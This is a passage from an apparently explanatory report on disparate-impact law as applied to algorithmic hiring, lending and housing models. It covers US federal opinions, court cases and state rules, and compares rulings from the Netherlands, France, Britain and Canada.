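Three days later the Office advised the FTC that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Unlike the Title VII opinion, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) relies mainly on the statute's wording, which lacks the catch-all phrase about effects found in Title VII, the ADEA and the Fair Housing Act.

The Fair Housing Act's lending section is the hardest for the Office to explain, because it also lacks that phrase but the Court has read it to cover effects. The Office answered that the Court borrowed this reading from the neighboring section, which contains the catch-all phrase, and that the ECOA has no comparable section. The Office also gave little weight to the 1976 committee reports that endorsed *Griggs*, because the amendments they accompanied added protected groups but did not change the ban itself.

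This is a respectable argument from the text, though the Office took a softer position in 2018, when it told the CFPB that the ECOA could reasonably be read to cover effects. Courts still deferred to agencies then, so the Office had to decide only whether the reading was permissible. Since *Loper Bright*, it has looked for the best reading.

Like the CFPB's new rule, the opinion leaves lenders liable for deliberately using proxies for protected traits. On this reading, if software chose the input and nobody meant it as a proxy, a borrower harmed by the model would have no federal claim unless the loan was for housing.

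The two opinions are also hard to reconcile. The credit opinion lists Title VII among the statutes that expressly provide for disparate-impact liability, and describes that liability as covering practices that nobody intended to be discriminatory. The Title VII opinion confines the same provision to practices that suggest likely intent. If the credit opinion is right, Congress can restore effects claims by adding a phrase to the ECOA, but that would not help if the constitutional argument is right.

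### The text that Congress wrote

Opponents of the Title VII opinion start with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute. Congress stated that it wanted to codify business necessity as defined in *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A narrow reading can avoid a constitutional problem only if the text allows it. Presuming that common requirements are job-related comes close to reversing the burden that Congress put on employers.

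The National Women's Law Center (2026), which campaigns for women's rights, objects that the Office cannot change the law and that its three limits would make claims harder to prove than courts have required. Morenoff, by contrast, argues in *Disparate-Impact Liability* that commentators were wrong to think the 1991 Act ratified *Griggs*. This is hard to reconcile with a provision that sets out how a plaintiff proves "disparate impact".

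The Office also relied on the word "reasonable" in *Inclusive Communities*, in the Court's discussion of how defendants may justify their policies. The Court took the word from *Griggs*, which allowed tests that are a reasonable measure of job performance. In the same passage, the Court wrote that housing developers may keep a policy if they can prove it is "necessary to achieve a valid interest", which requires more than a rational purpose.

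### The safeguards of 2015

*Inclusive Communities* is the strongest precedent for effects liability because the majority considered the constitutional problem before ruling. Justice Kennedy accepted that liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions and might lead defendants to adopt quotas. His opinion included safeguards meant to prevent this, such as a robust causality requirement. He also confined liability to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and warned judges against ordering racial targets.

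The Office treats these safeguards as the outer limits of what the Constitution allows and reads each one strictly. But the majority never required that discriminatory intent be likely. It valued effects claims partly because they can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility, though it did not limit them to those cases. It also wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve housing problems by race-neutral means.

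### Changing a practice and choosing people

Employers can avoid liability without looking at any applicant's race when they hire. They can drop a requirement that doesn't predict job performance, choose a better test, or prove that the existing one works. Title VII forbids them to adjust scores by race, and *Ricci* forbids them to discard results because of race without strong evidence that the law requires it. An employer that responds to disparate-impact law with quotas therefore violates Title VII.

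The *Ricci* majority also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before it gives a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Richard Primus, a law professor whom the Office cites, argued in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010) that courts could read *Ricci* narrowly. On that reading, New Haven's mistake was to take an opportunity away from identifiable people who had already earned it. An employer that compares Models A and B on past data before scoring anyone does not take an opportunity away from any identifiable person.

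The Office's broader view is hard to reconcile with its own third limit. If a plaintiff shows that Model B works equally well, the employer's refusal to adopt it is evidence of discrimination against Black applicants. But the Office would regard adopting Model B because of its racial results as discrimination against the 18 white applicants who lose places. Title VII makes an employer liable when it "refuses to adopt" such an alternative, so Congress must have thought that adopting one was lawful.

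Supporters of the opinion can fairly reply that validation is expensive. The Office counted 34 items of documentation that the 1978 guidelines treat as essential for a study linking test scores to job performance. A small employer may find it cheaper to quietly hire to meet demographic targets. That incentive may be real, but the opinion includes no estimate of how often employers act on it, and its main example, New Haven, lost in court. The cost argument is also weaker for AI, because a company that trains a model to predict performance already has to measure how well it predicts.

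Scholars and practitioners disagree about the opinion. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a law professor's post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called it "earth-shattering" and praised Gail Heriot, who has argued for years that disparate-impact law makes almost every employment practice presumptively illegal. De Kervor and Levine see the opinion as part of an attempt to reverse the progress of the civil rights movement. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, warned that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases" when she opposed the agency's new enforcement plan, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Despite its title, the article concludes that the opinion is "not an obituary" for disparate-impact claims.

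### Saint-Jean v. Emigrant

Courts have continued to uphold effects claims. Between 2004 and 2009, Emigrant, a New York lender, made refinancing loans to eight Black homeowners without checking whether they could repay. The loans went to people with credit scores below 600 and a lot of equity in their homes, and a late payment could raise the interest rate to 18%. Felipe Howell borrowed $200,750 against a house worth $430,000. He could not keep up with the payments, and Emigrant bought the house in foreclosure for $1,000.

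These loans made up 23% of Emigrant's refinancing in neighborhoods where at most 10% of residents were Black or Latino, and as much as 45% where more than 80% were. A jury found that the program discriminated, and the borrowers won $722,044 after a second trial over damages.

In *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage Co.* (2025), Emigrant wanted the jury told that the plaintiffs had to prove "robust causality", a phrase from *Inclusive Communities*. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the result and said ordinary causation was enough. It pointed to an earlier case in which it had found a disparate impact even though the gap came from economic inequalities that the defendant had not created. The Office of Legal Counsel demands much more of plaintiffs. The choice between these views could decide a case about a model that relies on credit history or schooling, since those inputs usually reflect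 inequalities that arose elsewhere.

Judge Michael Park dissented partly because of the instruction on disparate impact, according to National Mortgage News' *Supreme Court rejects Emigrant's reverse redlining appeal*. Emigrant's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to clarify robust causality, on which it said the appeals courts had split, or else to overrule *Inclusive Communities*. Its later *Supplemental Brief for Petitioners* (2025) told the justices that the Justice Department had repealed its Title VI rules.

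The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026, as Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reported. A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, and the case was a poor test of effects liability because the borrowers had also proved intentional discrimination, with evidence that Emigrant spent 76% of its advertising budget on four newspapers with Black and Hispanic readers. The case also did not settle whether the ECOA covers effects. The borrowers sued under both the ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, but Emigrant did not argue in its objections to the instruction that the ECOA excludes effects.

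### What only the Supreme Court can settle

Lower courts must follow *Griggs* and *Inclusive Communities* until the Supreme Court changes them, so they cannot simply adopt the Office's presumption in favor of diploma requirements. They could still decide whether the Constitution permits Title VII's disparate-impact provision, which *Ricci* left open, but only a Supreme Court ruling would bind the whole country. When the Court decided *Callais*, two of the five justices in the *Inclusive Communities* majority were still serving, as were three of the four dissenters.

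The question could reach the Supreme Court in several ways. The Volokh Conspiracy post expects the EEOC to sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact suits. A company sued on those grounds would cite Title VII in its defense, and the Court would have to decide how far the statute can justify the company's decisions. An employer or vendor facing a private suit, as Workday is, could instead argue that the disparate-impact provision is unconstitutional. The judge would then have to notify the Justice Department, which normally defends federal statutes but now has an opinion against the usual reading of this one. The plaintiffs' lawyers might have to defend it alone.

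The two lawsuits over the CFPB's credit rule are more advanced, but they mainly concern the ECOA's wording and the agency's procedure, so the Court could decide them without reaching the Constitution. Disputes over causation may also return. In *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), a disparate-impact case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief urging the Fifth Circuit to uphold the credit union's victory.

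A schools case raises the question of whether changing a neutral practice can itself be racial discrimination. Montgomery County, Maryland, changed admissions to its magnet middle schools, and the Association for Education Fairness, which opposed the changes, lost in the Fourth Circuit in February 2026. The Association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in its *Petition for writ of certiorari* (2026), filed that June, and the justices had not acted on it by mid-July. A broad ruling for the Association would put employers at greater risk when they choose a model for its smaller racial gap, even if the ruling left Title VII untouched.

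A ruling that effects liability is unconstitutional would also threaten state laws, because the equal protection clause binds states directly. Watson (2026), in *The Coming Collision*, a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that California's disparate-impact law is already open to such a challenge. Such a ruling would put the California claims against Workday at risk along with the federal ones.

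The constitutional objection is much weaker for other outcome-based duties. The Office set age claims aside because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect ground like race. The Supreme Court takes the same view of disability, so the problem Scalia described does not arise when a law requires an employer to provide captions for a deaf applicant or drop a test that needlessly screens out blind people. Even if the Office won completely, those duties would remain.

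## Can private lawsuits and the states replace federal enforcement?

Private plaintiffs and states can still bring the cases that federal agencies have dropped. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, labor economists and lawyers have warned employers that the Office of Legal Counsel opinion on Title VII will not protect them from private or state lawsuits. But most people whom a model rejects lack the investigators, subpoenas and budget that the agencies had.

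### What a private plaintiff needs

A plaintiff must first learn that a model was used in the decision. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants about certain automated hiring tools, but the city received only two complaints in two years, according to a state audit described in National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). Some applicants may never have received the notice. The auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed.

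Plaintiffs also need data, which the company usually keeps private until a judge orders it released. Some collect their own, but few people can pay for a survey before they know whether they have a case. Black homeowners who sued State Farm in 2022 over software that screens insurance claims for fraud relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black homeowners reported more paperwork than white ones. A federal judge in Chicago let part of the case proceed in 2023.

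Employment cases are especially hard to finance. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A worker who proves a disparate impact can get a court order and back pay, and the court can make the employer pay the worker's lawyers and experts. In the earlier example, a model advances 40% of white applicants and 28% of 500 Black applicants. At the white rate, 60 more Black applicants would have advanced. If the employer hires one in ten of those who advance, six fewer Black applicants were hired because of the model. At $20,000 in lost wages per job, the claim is worth $120,000, or about $333 for each of the 360 Black applicants the model rejected. A lawyer working for a third of the total would earn $40,000, and a statistician could easily cost more.

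Court-ordered fees can make up the difference, but only if the court recognizes the plaintiff as having won. In *Buckhannon* (2001), a housing and disability case, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot collect fees merely because their suit led the defendant to change its conduct. Private plaintiffs who sue a business under the ADA's public access rules can get a court order but not damages, so if the business replaces its inaccessible chatbot before judgment, their lawyer may get nothing. The Fair Housing Act allows damages without proof of intent, which helps explain why private lawyers have been more willing to sue over tenant screening.

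An arbitration clause can prevent a group lawsuit. Many companies make customers or workers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually, and the Supreme Court has upheld such terms for both consumers and employees. Clauses in job applications can also prevent group lawsuits by applicants. An individual can rarely afford to prove a disparate impact, because the proof requires an expert and the records of many other people. In 2015 the CFPB found arbitration clauses in the contracts covering about half of outstanding credit card debt. Congress canceled the agency's 2017 rule restricting these clauses, but federal law bars them in home mortgages.

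Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the EEOC seek money for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate. When an agency stops bringing such cases, people bound by these clauses may lose their only route to a group claim in court.

### How private suits have fared

Nobody appears to keep a complete count of suits over discriminatory AI, and the EEOC's published statistics do not separate out charges that involve software. The table lists seven of the best-known private suits over the unequal effects of software or an algorithm.

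| Suit and year filed | What it challenges | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* (2018) | Criminal record screening of tenants | Company won the housing claims at trial in 2023; plaintiffs appealed |
| *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2022) | Automated mortgage underwriting | Judge refused to certify a class in August 2025 |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* (2022) | Tenant scores | Settled in 2024 for up to $2.275 million |
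| *Huskey v. State Farm* (2022) | Fraud screening of home insurance claims | Part of the case survived a motion to dismiss in 2023 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* (2023) | Applicant screening | Hearing on class certification due in March 2027 |
| *Open Communities v. Harbor Group* (2023) | A leasing chatbot that turned away voucher holders | Settled in 2024 |
| *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* (2025) | Delivery of college ads | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2025 |

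None of the seven cases has ended in a judgment that a model's effects were unlawful. Judges have often let cases proceed, but plaintiffs have struggled to prove their claims or to sue as a group. The Wells Fargo decision left roughly 119,000 mortgage applicants to sue individually or give up.

Five of the seven suits rely on the Fair Housing Act, although hiring software probably affects at least as many people. The Act's damages and broad wording help plaintiffs, as do the organizations that specialize in enforcing it.

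### The fair housing groups

Nonprofit groups or local agencies were plaintiffs in four of the seven suits. They can find discrimination that a renter would miss by sending testers who pose as renters and comparing the answers they get. Open Communities, a group near Chicago, alleged that Harbor Group Management's chatbot rejected people who said they would pay with a housing voucher. A renter who got that answer might have moved on without suspecting that the rejection was unlawful.

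A group that sues in its own name must show that the discrimination harmed it. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue because a landlord's lies to Black renters had impaired its counseling work. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court declined to extend that ruling and held that an organization cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a practice. A group that counsels renters can still rely on *Havens*, but one that only studies algorithms probably cannot.

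Private groups handle about three in four of the country's housing discrimination complaints, according to Glover (2026), in *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling*, a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance. Many depend on grants from HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program, which Congress created in 1987. HUD typically awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 each. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend none of the 2025 budget on private enforcement work or multi-year grants. It planned to give five recipients $46 million of the $56 million available, including $25 million for a law school.

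On August 26, Judge Myong Joun of the federal court in Boston struck down the plan. *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* (Raymond, 2026) reports that HUD defended the changes as a modernization that would broaden participation. Joun found that HUD had not given a reasoned explanation, and wrote that the plan "effectively bars the very housing organizations" that had carried out the program for years. The groups can still seek funding, but after a ruling of this kind an agency can usually try again with better reasons.

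HUD has also tried to cancel nearly $56 million in separate grants for housing counseling. On September 30, Judge Jia Cobb in Washington temporarily stopped that money from returning to the Treasury (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The judge had not yet decided whether the cancellation was lawful.

### What Massachusetts got from Earnest

A state attorney general can investigate before suing, so the state does not need an applicant who already suspects a model. Massachusetts used this power against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change its practices, without admitting it had broken the law.

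The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. The federal Education Department calculates this rate from how often a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose two nurses have the same income and credit history, but 15% of borrowers from the first nurse's college default, compared with 3% from the second's. The first nurse would get a lower score because of how other people had repaid their loans. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way.

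The state also objected to three other practices:

- Until June 2023, the company automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before considering whether they could repay.
- Employees who rejected applicants had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the model's inputs, including information about the applicant's college. Some applicants therefore received wrong explanations.
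- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. It also designed a later model partly to reproduce the decisions of the earlier one, which rested on weights that staff had chosen by judgment.

The last allegation went beyond federal discrimination law, which a lender does not break merely by failing to test its model. Massachusetts treated this failure as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer protection statute, because customers reasonably expected the company to use its technology lawfully. The state's claim about the Cohort Default Rate, by contrast, relied partly on the ECOA. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from its credit rules, so a lender facing the same claim today would have a stronger defense.

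Earnest must now test its models and automatic rejection rules at least once a year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as an input, and it must drop the green card rule. For four years after each decision, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the outcome, the price and any later default. An expert would need these records to look for a less discriminatory model.

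The settlement does not define how large a gap is too large or require Earnest to adopt a fairer model if it finds one. Earnest's reports go to the attorney general, who must keep confidential information secret, so borrowers may never see the test results. The state can spend the $2.5 million as it chooses, and borrowers are not guaranteed any of it.

Other states could copy the approach. Every state has a consumer protection law, but some cover only deception and some exempt lenders. Massachusetts had already told companies in April 2024 that its existing laws applied to AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

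### New state rules on unequal effects

New Jersey has gone furthest in putting the general duty into written rules. Its disparate-impact rules took effect on December 15, 2025, and cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and places open to the public. State officials stressed that the rules "do not create additional liability" because they interpret an existing statute, the Law Against Discrimination (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach*, 2025). But the rules settle several questions that federal law leaves open.

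The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) require a landlord to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The landlord can do this by showing which options it considered and why it chose as it did. A landlord that bought a tenant-screening score without comparing it with anything else would have little evidence to offer. In employment cases, the worker must identify a less discriminatory alternative, as under Title VII.

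They also let people challenge a policy that will "predictably" have an unequal effect once the company has finalized it, even if it has not yet taken effect. A complainant must offer real evidence, which can include national statistics like those Mary Louis used against SafeRent. A company that relies on a vendor's system must take reasonable steps to make sure the system complies with the law.

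The rules give the example of a hiring tool trained on a company's mostly white, male staff, which might score a woman lower because her résumé lists "women's field hockey" instead of "football". Under the rules, an employer that uses a tool without adequate testing may cause a disparate impact, although the lack of testing is not itself a violation. The rules also tell employers to give everyone "equivalent notice" of job openings, which could help applicants challenge the algorithms that deliver job ads.

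New Jersey has also incorporated the 1978 federal selection guidelines, with their four-fifths rule, and applies them to every trait its law protects. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, New Jersey employers will probably still have to follow them as state law.

California's employment rules took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to any computational process that makes or helps make an employment decision, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Their definition of an employer's agent covers vendors that perform traditional employer functions such as screening applicants, the theory Judge Lin accepted in *Mobley*.

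Under the California rules, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer that keeps its tests privileged, as many lawyers advise, may have no such evidence to show a judge.

New York and Illinois have written disparate impact liability into their statutes. On December 19, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that explicitly bans employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025). The law took effect immediately. Lewandoski, in *New York*, describes a three-step test like the one in Title VII. Illinois followed on July 31, 2026, with the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, which Rubino (2026), in *Illinois Joins Other States in Codifying Disparate Impact Liability*, presents as a response to the federal retreat. The act takes effect on January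 1, 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026).

State law also covers some small employers that Title VII leaves out. California's statute generally applies to employers with at least five employees, and New Jersey's and New York's have no minimum. A ten-person firm, which Title VII does not cover, could therefore face a claim in any of the three states.

In September 2026, three months after the Office's opinion on Title VII, 14 state attorneys general took the opposite position in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It calls disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and argues that the president and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination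 Protections* (Smith, 2026). It creates no new duties, but it shows companies that these states still intend to sue.

### Federal pressure on the states

The April 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to identify state laws that impose disparate-impact liability and determine whether federal law overrides them. The follow-up steps that the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists all concern federal rules and guidance, not suits against states.

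Title VII would be an obstacle to a suit because it preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government could argue that a state law does this when it leads an employer to replace a model because of its racial results. That argument depends on the Office of Legal Counsel's broad definition of intentional discrimination.

The federal government can also weaken state enforcement by withholding money. The EEOC has cut its funding for state agencies' work on disparate-impact cases, according to Epstein Becker Green.

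In December 2025 President Trump signed a second order, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. That argument misdescribes most choices between models. When a lender picks Model 2 over Model 1, it replaces one imperfect estimate of who will repay with another that is about as accurate.

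An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add a ban to the annual defense bill failed that December, and Congress had not passed one by fall 2026.

The House version of the 2025 ban exempted requirements in general laws that treat AI the same as comparable systems. A technology-neutral law such as New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination would probably have survived, while rules that single out automated tools would have been at greater risk. Even if a court struck down California's rules on automated decisions, the state's general anti-discrimination law would still apply to those decisions.

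### Who is left without an enforcer

Renters and mortgage applicants have the best chance of finding someone to bring their case. Their statute clearly covers discriminatory effects and allows damages, and specialist groups work in much of the country. The main weakness now is those groups' federal funding.

Job applicants' protection depends heavily on where they live. The National Law Review names eight states that have kept or expanded disparate-impact liability, including California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York. About four in ten Americans live in one of these states or one of the others whose attorneys general signed the September guidance. Some other states also have disparate-impact laws. Texas's new AI law requires proof of intent, but the state's older employment statute has a disparate-impact clause modeled on Title VII. Mississippi has no general ban on job discrimination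 by private employers, so an applicant rejected by a model there must rely on federal law.

The difference between states is clearest in age claims. Federal appeals courts have ruled that rejected applicants in Illinois and Georgia cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. From January 2027, an older applicant in Chicago should be able to bring one under state law, while an applicant in Atlanta will have no comparable claim.

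Title VI now does little to protect people who rely on public programs from a model's unequal effects, and the state attorney general usually defends the agencies that run those programs. A 2003 Illinois law lets people sue state and local governments over racial effects, and California allows similar suits over state-funded programs. Most states have no equivalent.

Someone rejected for a credit card by a national bank's model may have the least recourse. The ECOA may no longer cover discriminatory effects, an arbitration clause may block a class action, and federal examiners have stopped looking for disparities. Massachusetts demanded records from Earnest, which is not a bank, but a state attorney general cannot do the same with a national bank. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that states may sue national banks to enforce state fair lending laws but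 may not use their own subpoenas to inspect them, so a state would have to file suit before it could see the model.

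## How have comparable duties been applied to algorithms outside the United States?

American plaintiffs who challenge a model often fail because a company holds the data, or because no statute binds the firm that runs the model. Rulings from the Netherlands, France, Britain and Canada help show which of these obstacles come from American statutes and court rules, and which may arise wherever judges have to decide what a model does to people.

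### Indirect discrimination and proportionality

European law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Britain took the idea from *Griggs* when it wrote its Sex Discrimination Act in 1975, and EU directives now require every member state to ban it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the main directives define it similarly. A neutral rule or practice is unlawful if it puts people of one sex or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organization shows that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, the practice must be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

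This proportionality test combines the second and third steps of the American one and puts the burden of both on the defendant. In the lending example, Model 2 would have approved more of group B with one extra default. In an American court, the rejected applicant usually has to find Model 2 and show that the lender could have used it. In a European court, the lender has to show that it needed Model 1, which is hard if it never tried anything else. British judges also weigh the harm to the group against the importance of the aim, so a judge could reject Model 1 while accepting that Model 2 costs slightly more. But firms can't easily predict how a judge will weigh the two.

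Two older cases help people challenge opaque systems. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union showed that a company paid women 6.85% less than men on average under a pay system that employees could not follow. The EU's highest court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates did not have to show why, although the employer could still try to justify the test. An applicant could make the same argument about a model that nobody can explain.

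But rejected applicants in the EU have no general right under these directives to the employer's records. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice turned down a Russian-born software engineer without an interview. The EU court held that she could not demand to know whether the company had hired someone else, or why. It added that a judge could count a refusal to disclose any information as evidence of discrimination.

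### Meta's job ads in the Netherlands and France

In 2023 two nonprofits, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained about Meta to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. Global Witness had placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries and recorded who saw them. Women made up 97% of the audience for receptionist jobs and men 96% of the audience for mechanic jobs, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a statement from their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. If equal numbers of men and women were eligible to see the mechanic ads, 46% of the showings would have had to go to women instead of men to match the eligible audience. Meta's US housing settlement limited this share to 10% for most ads.

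The Institute ruled against Meta on February 18, 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira reports that it treated showing job ads to Facebook users as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so it did not matter whether Meta was an employer or an employment agency. The tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination that Meta had to rebut. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor for and counteract stereotyping by its algorithm, and had not shown that it did so.

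The tests were evidence of a skew but not of its cause, which could have been competition from other advertisers. But under the Dutch approach, Meta had to prove any such explanation. It would also have had trouble arguing that the skew was necessary, because it already ran a system in the United States that reduces skew in job ads.

A court might take a harsher view than the Institute did. If an algorithm uses gender itself to choose an audience, a judge could call that direct discrimination (the European counterpart of disparate treatment), which EU law rarely allows anyone to justify.

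The Institute has also let companies correct their algorithms. In 2023 the dating app Breeze asked whether it could stop its matching algorithm from disadvantaging users with darker skin or a non-Dutch background, and the Institute answered that this would not be discrimination. The US Office of Legal Counsel would probably call a similar change intentional discrimination.

Dotto reports that the ruling on Meta is not legally binding, but that a court that later heard the dispute would have to consider it. Meta had argued that the Institute had no authority over the case, according to Global Witness' *Courts Push Back On Meta's Legal Strategy*.

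France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta had three months to outline corrective measures, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. Two national bodies have found the same skew unlawful, but neither could force Meta to remove it.

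### The facial recognition that nobody had checked

Section 149 of the Equality Act also requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality when they make decisions. Parliament created the forerunner of this public sector equality duty after a 1999 inquiry into the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism. Unlike a ban on indirect discrimination, the duty covers how a body makes a decision rather than the outcome, so a court asks whether the body made proper inquiries.

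Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, used this duty against South Wales Police. Between 2017 and 2019 the force mounted cameras at about 50 public events, and software compared the face of everyone who passed with a list of people who were wanted or otherwise of interest. The software may have scanned 500,000 faces in the first two years. Bridges, whose case was supported by the civil liberties group Liberty, said the cameras had filmed him twice.

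Bridges had no evidence that the software was biased, and the trial court found "an air of unreality" about his complaint. The Court of Appeal reversed that part of the ruling in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had never checked the software for bias, and the three judges reasoned that asking Bridges for proof "put the cart before the horse", because the public sector equality duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss.

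The police offered three answers:

- **An officer checked every match before anyone acted on it.** The judges replied that people also make mistakes in identifying faces, and that a check on each match did not tell the force whether the software was biased.
- **A constable had reviewed the alerts and seen no bias.** Of 290 alerts, 208 were false, including 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. But he did not know how many men and women had walked past, because the system deleted the faces that matched nobody. The 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men are consistent with opposite conclusions. If half of the people scanned were women, the software wrongly flagged women about a third less often than men. If a quarter were women, it wrongly flagged them twice as often.
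- **The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a balanced set of faces.** It would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that the police could not discharge their own duty by relying on it.

Secrecy about a vendor's model hurt the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*. In *Bridges* it hurt the organization that had bought the model.

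The court also found that the use of the cameras violated privacy law, but it granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The South Wales and London police later commissioned tests of the software, which the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between racial groups or between men and women at the stricter settings. At looser settings, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. Police can choose the setting, so they can use these results to decide how to use the software as well as whether to use it.

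A force that investigates thoroughly, finds a bias and continues anyway may still have satisfied the section 149 duty, because the judges leave the weight of each factor to the decision-maker. Anyone challenging the bias would then have to sue for indirect discrimination and prove a disadvantage.

### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used five psychological and statistical tools to estimate how dangerous he was, and considered some of the results when deciding on his security level and temporary absences. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert first complained in April 2000.

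In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted one of Ewert's two main claims and rejected the other. He won under section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the correctional service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate. The provision does not mention race or algorithms. The government argued that it covered only record-keeping, and two of the nine judges agreed. The other seven held that a risk score is also information about a prisoner.

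Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. The service had known of doubts about the tools since 2000 but had done no research on these five, though such research was feasible. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The majority also relied on a principle in the Act that prison policies must respect cultural differences.

All nine judges rejected Ewert's equality claim under section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. To succeed, he had to show that the tools actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought some cultural bias was likely but could not estimate its size.

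Reoffending records could have shown whether the tool was less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Suppose a tool rates 800 non-Indigenous and 200 Indigenous prisoners as high-risk, and 400 of the first group (50%) and 70 of the second (35%) reoffend after release. The rating then overstates the risk that Indigenous prisoners will reoffend, compared with non-Indigenous prisoners. A prison service is much better placed than a prisoner to do such a study. Ewert won his statutory claim because the service had not done this research, but he lost his equality claim because he lacked the evidence it could have provided.

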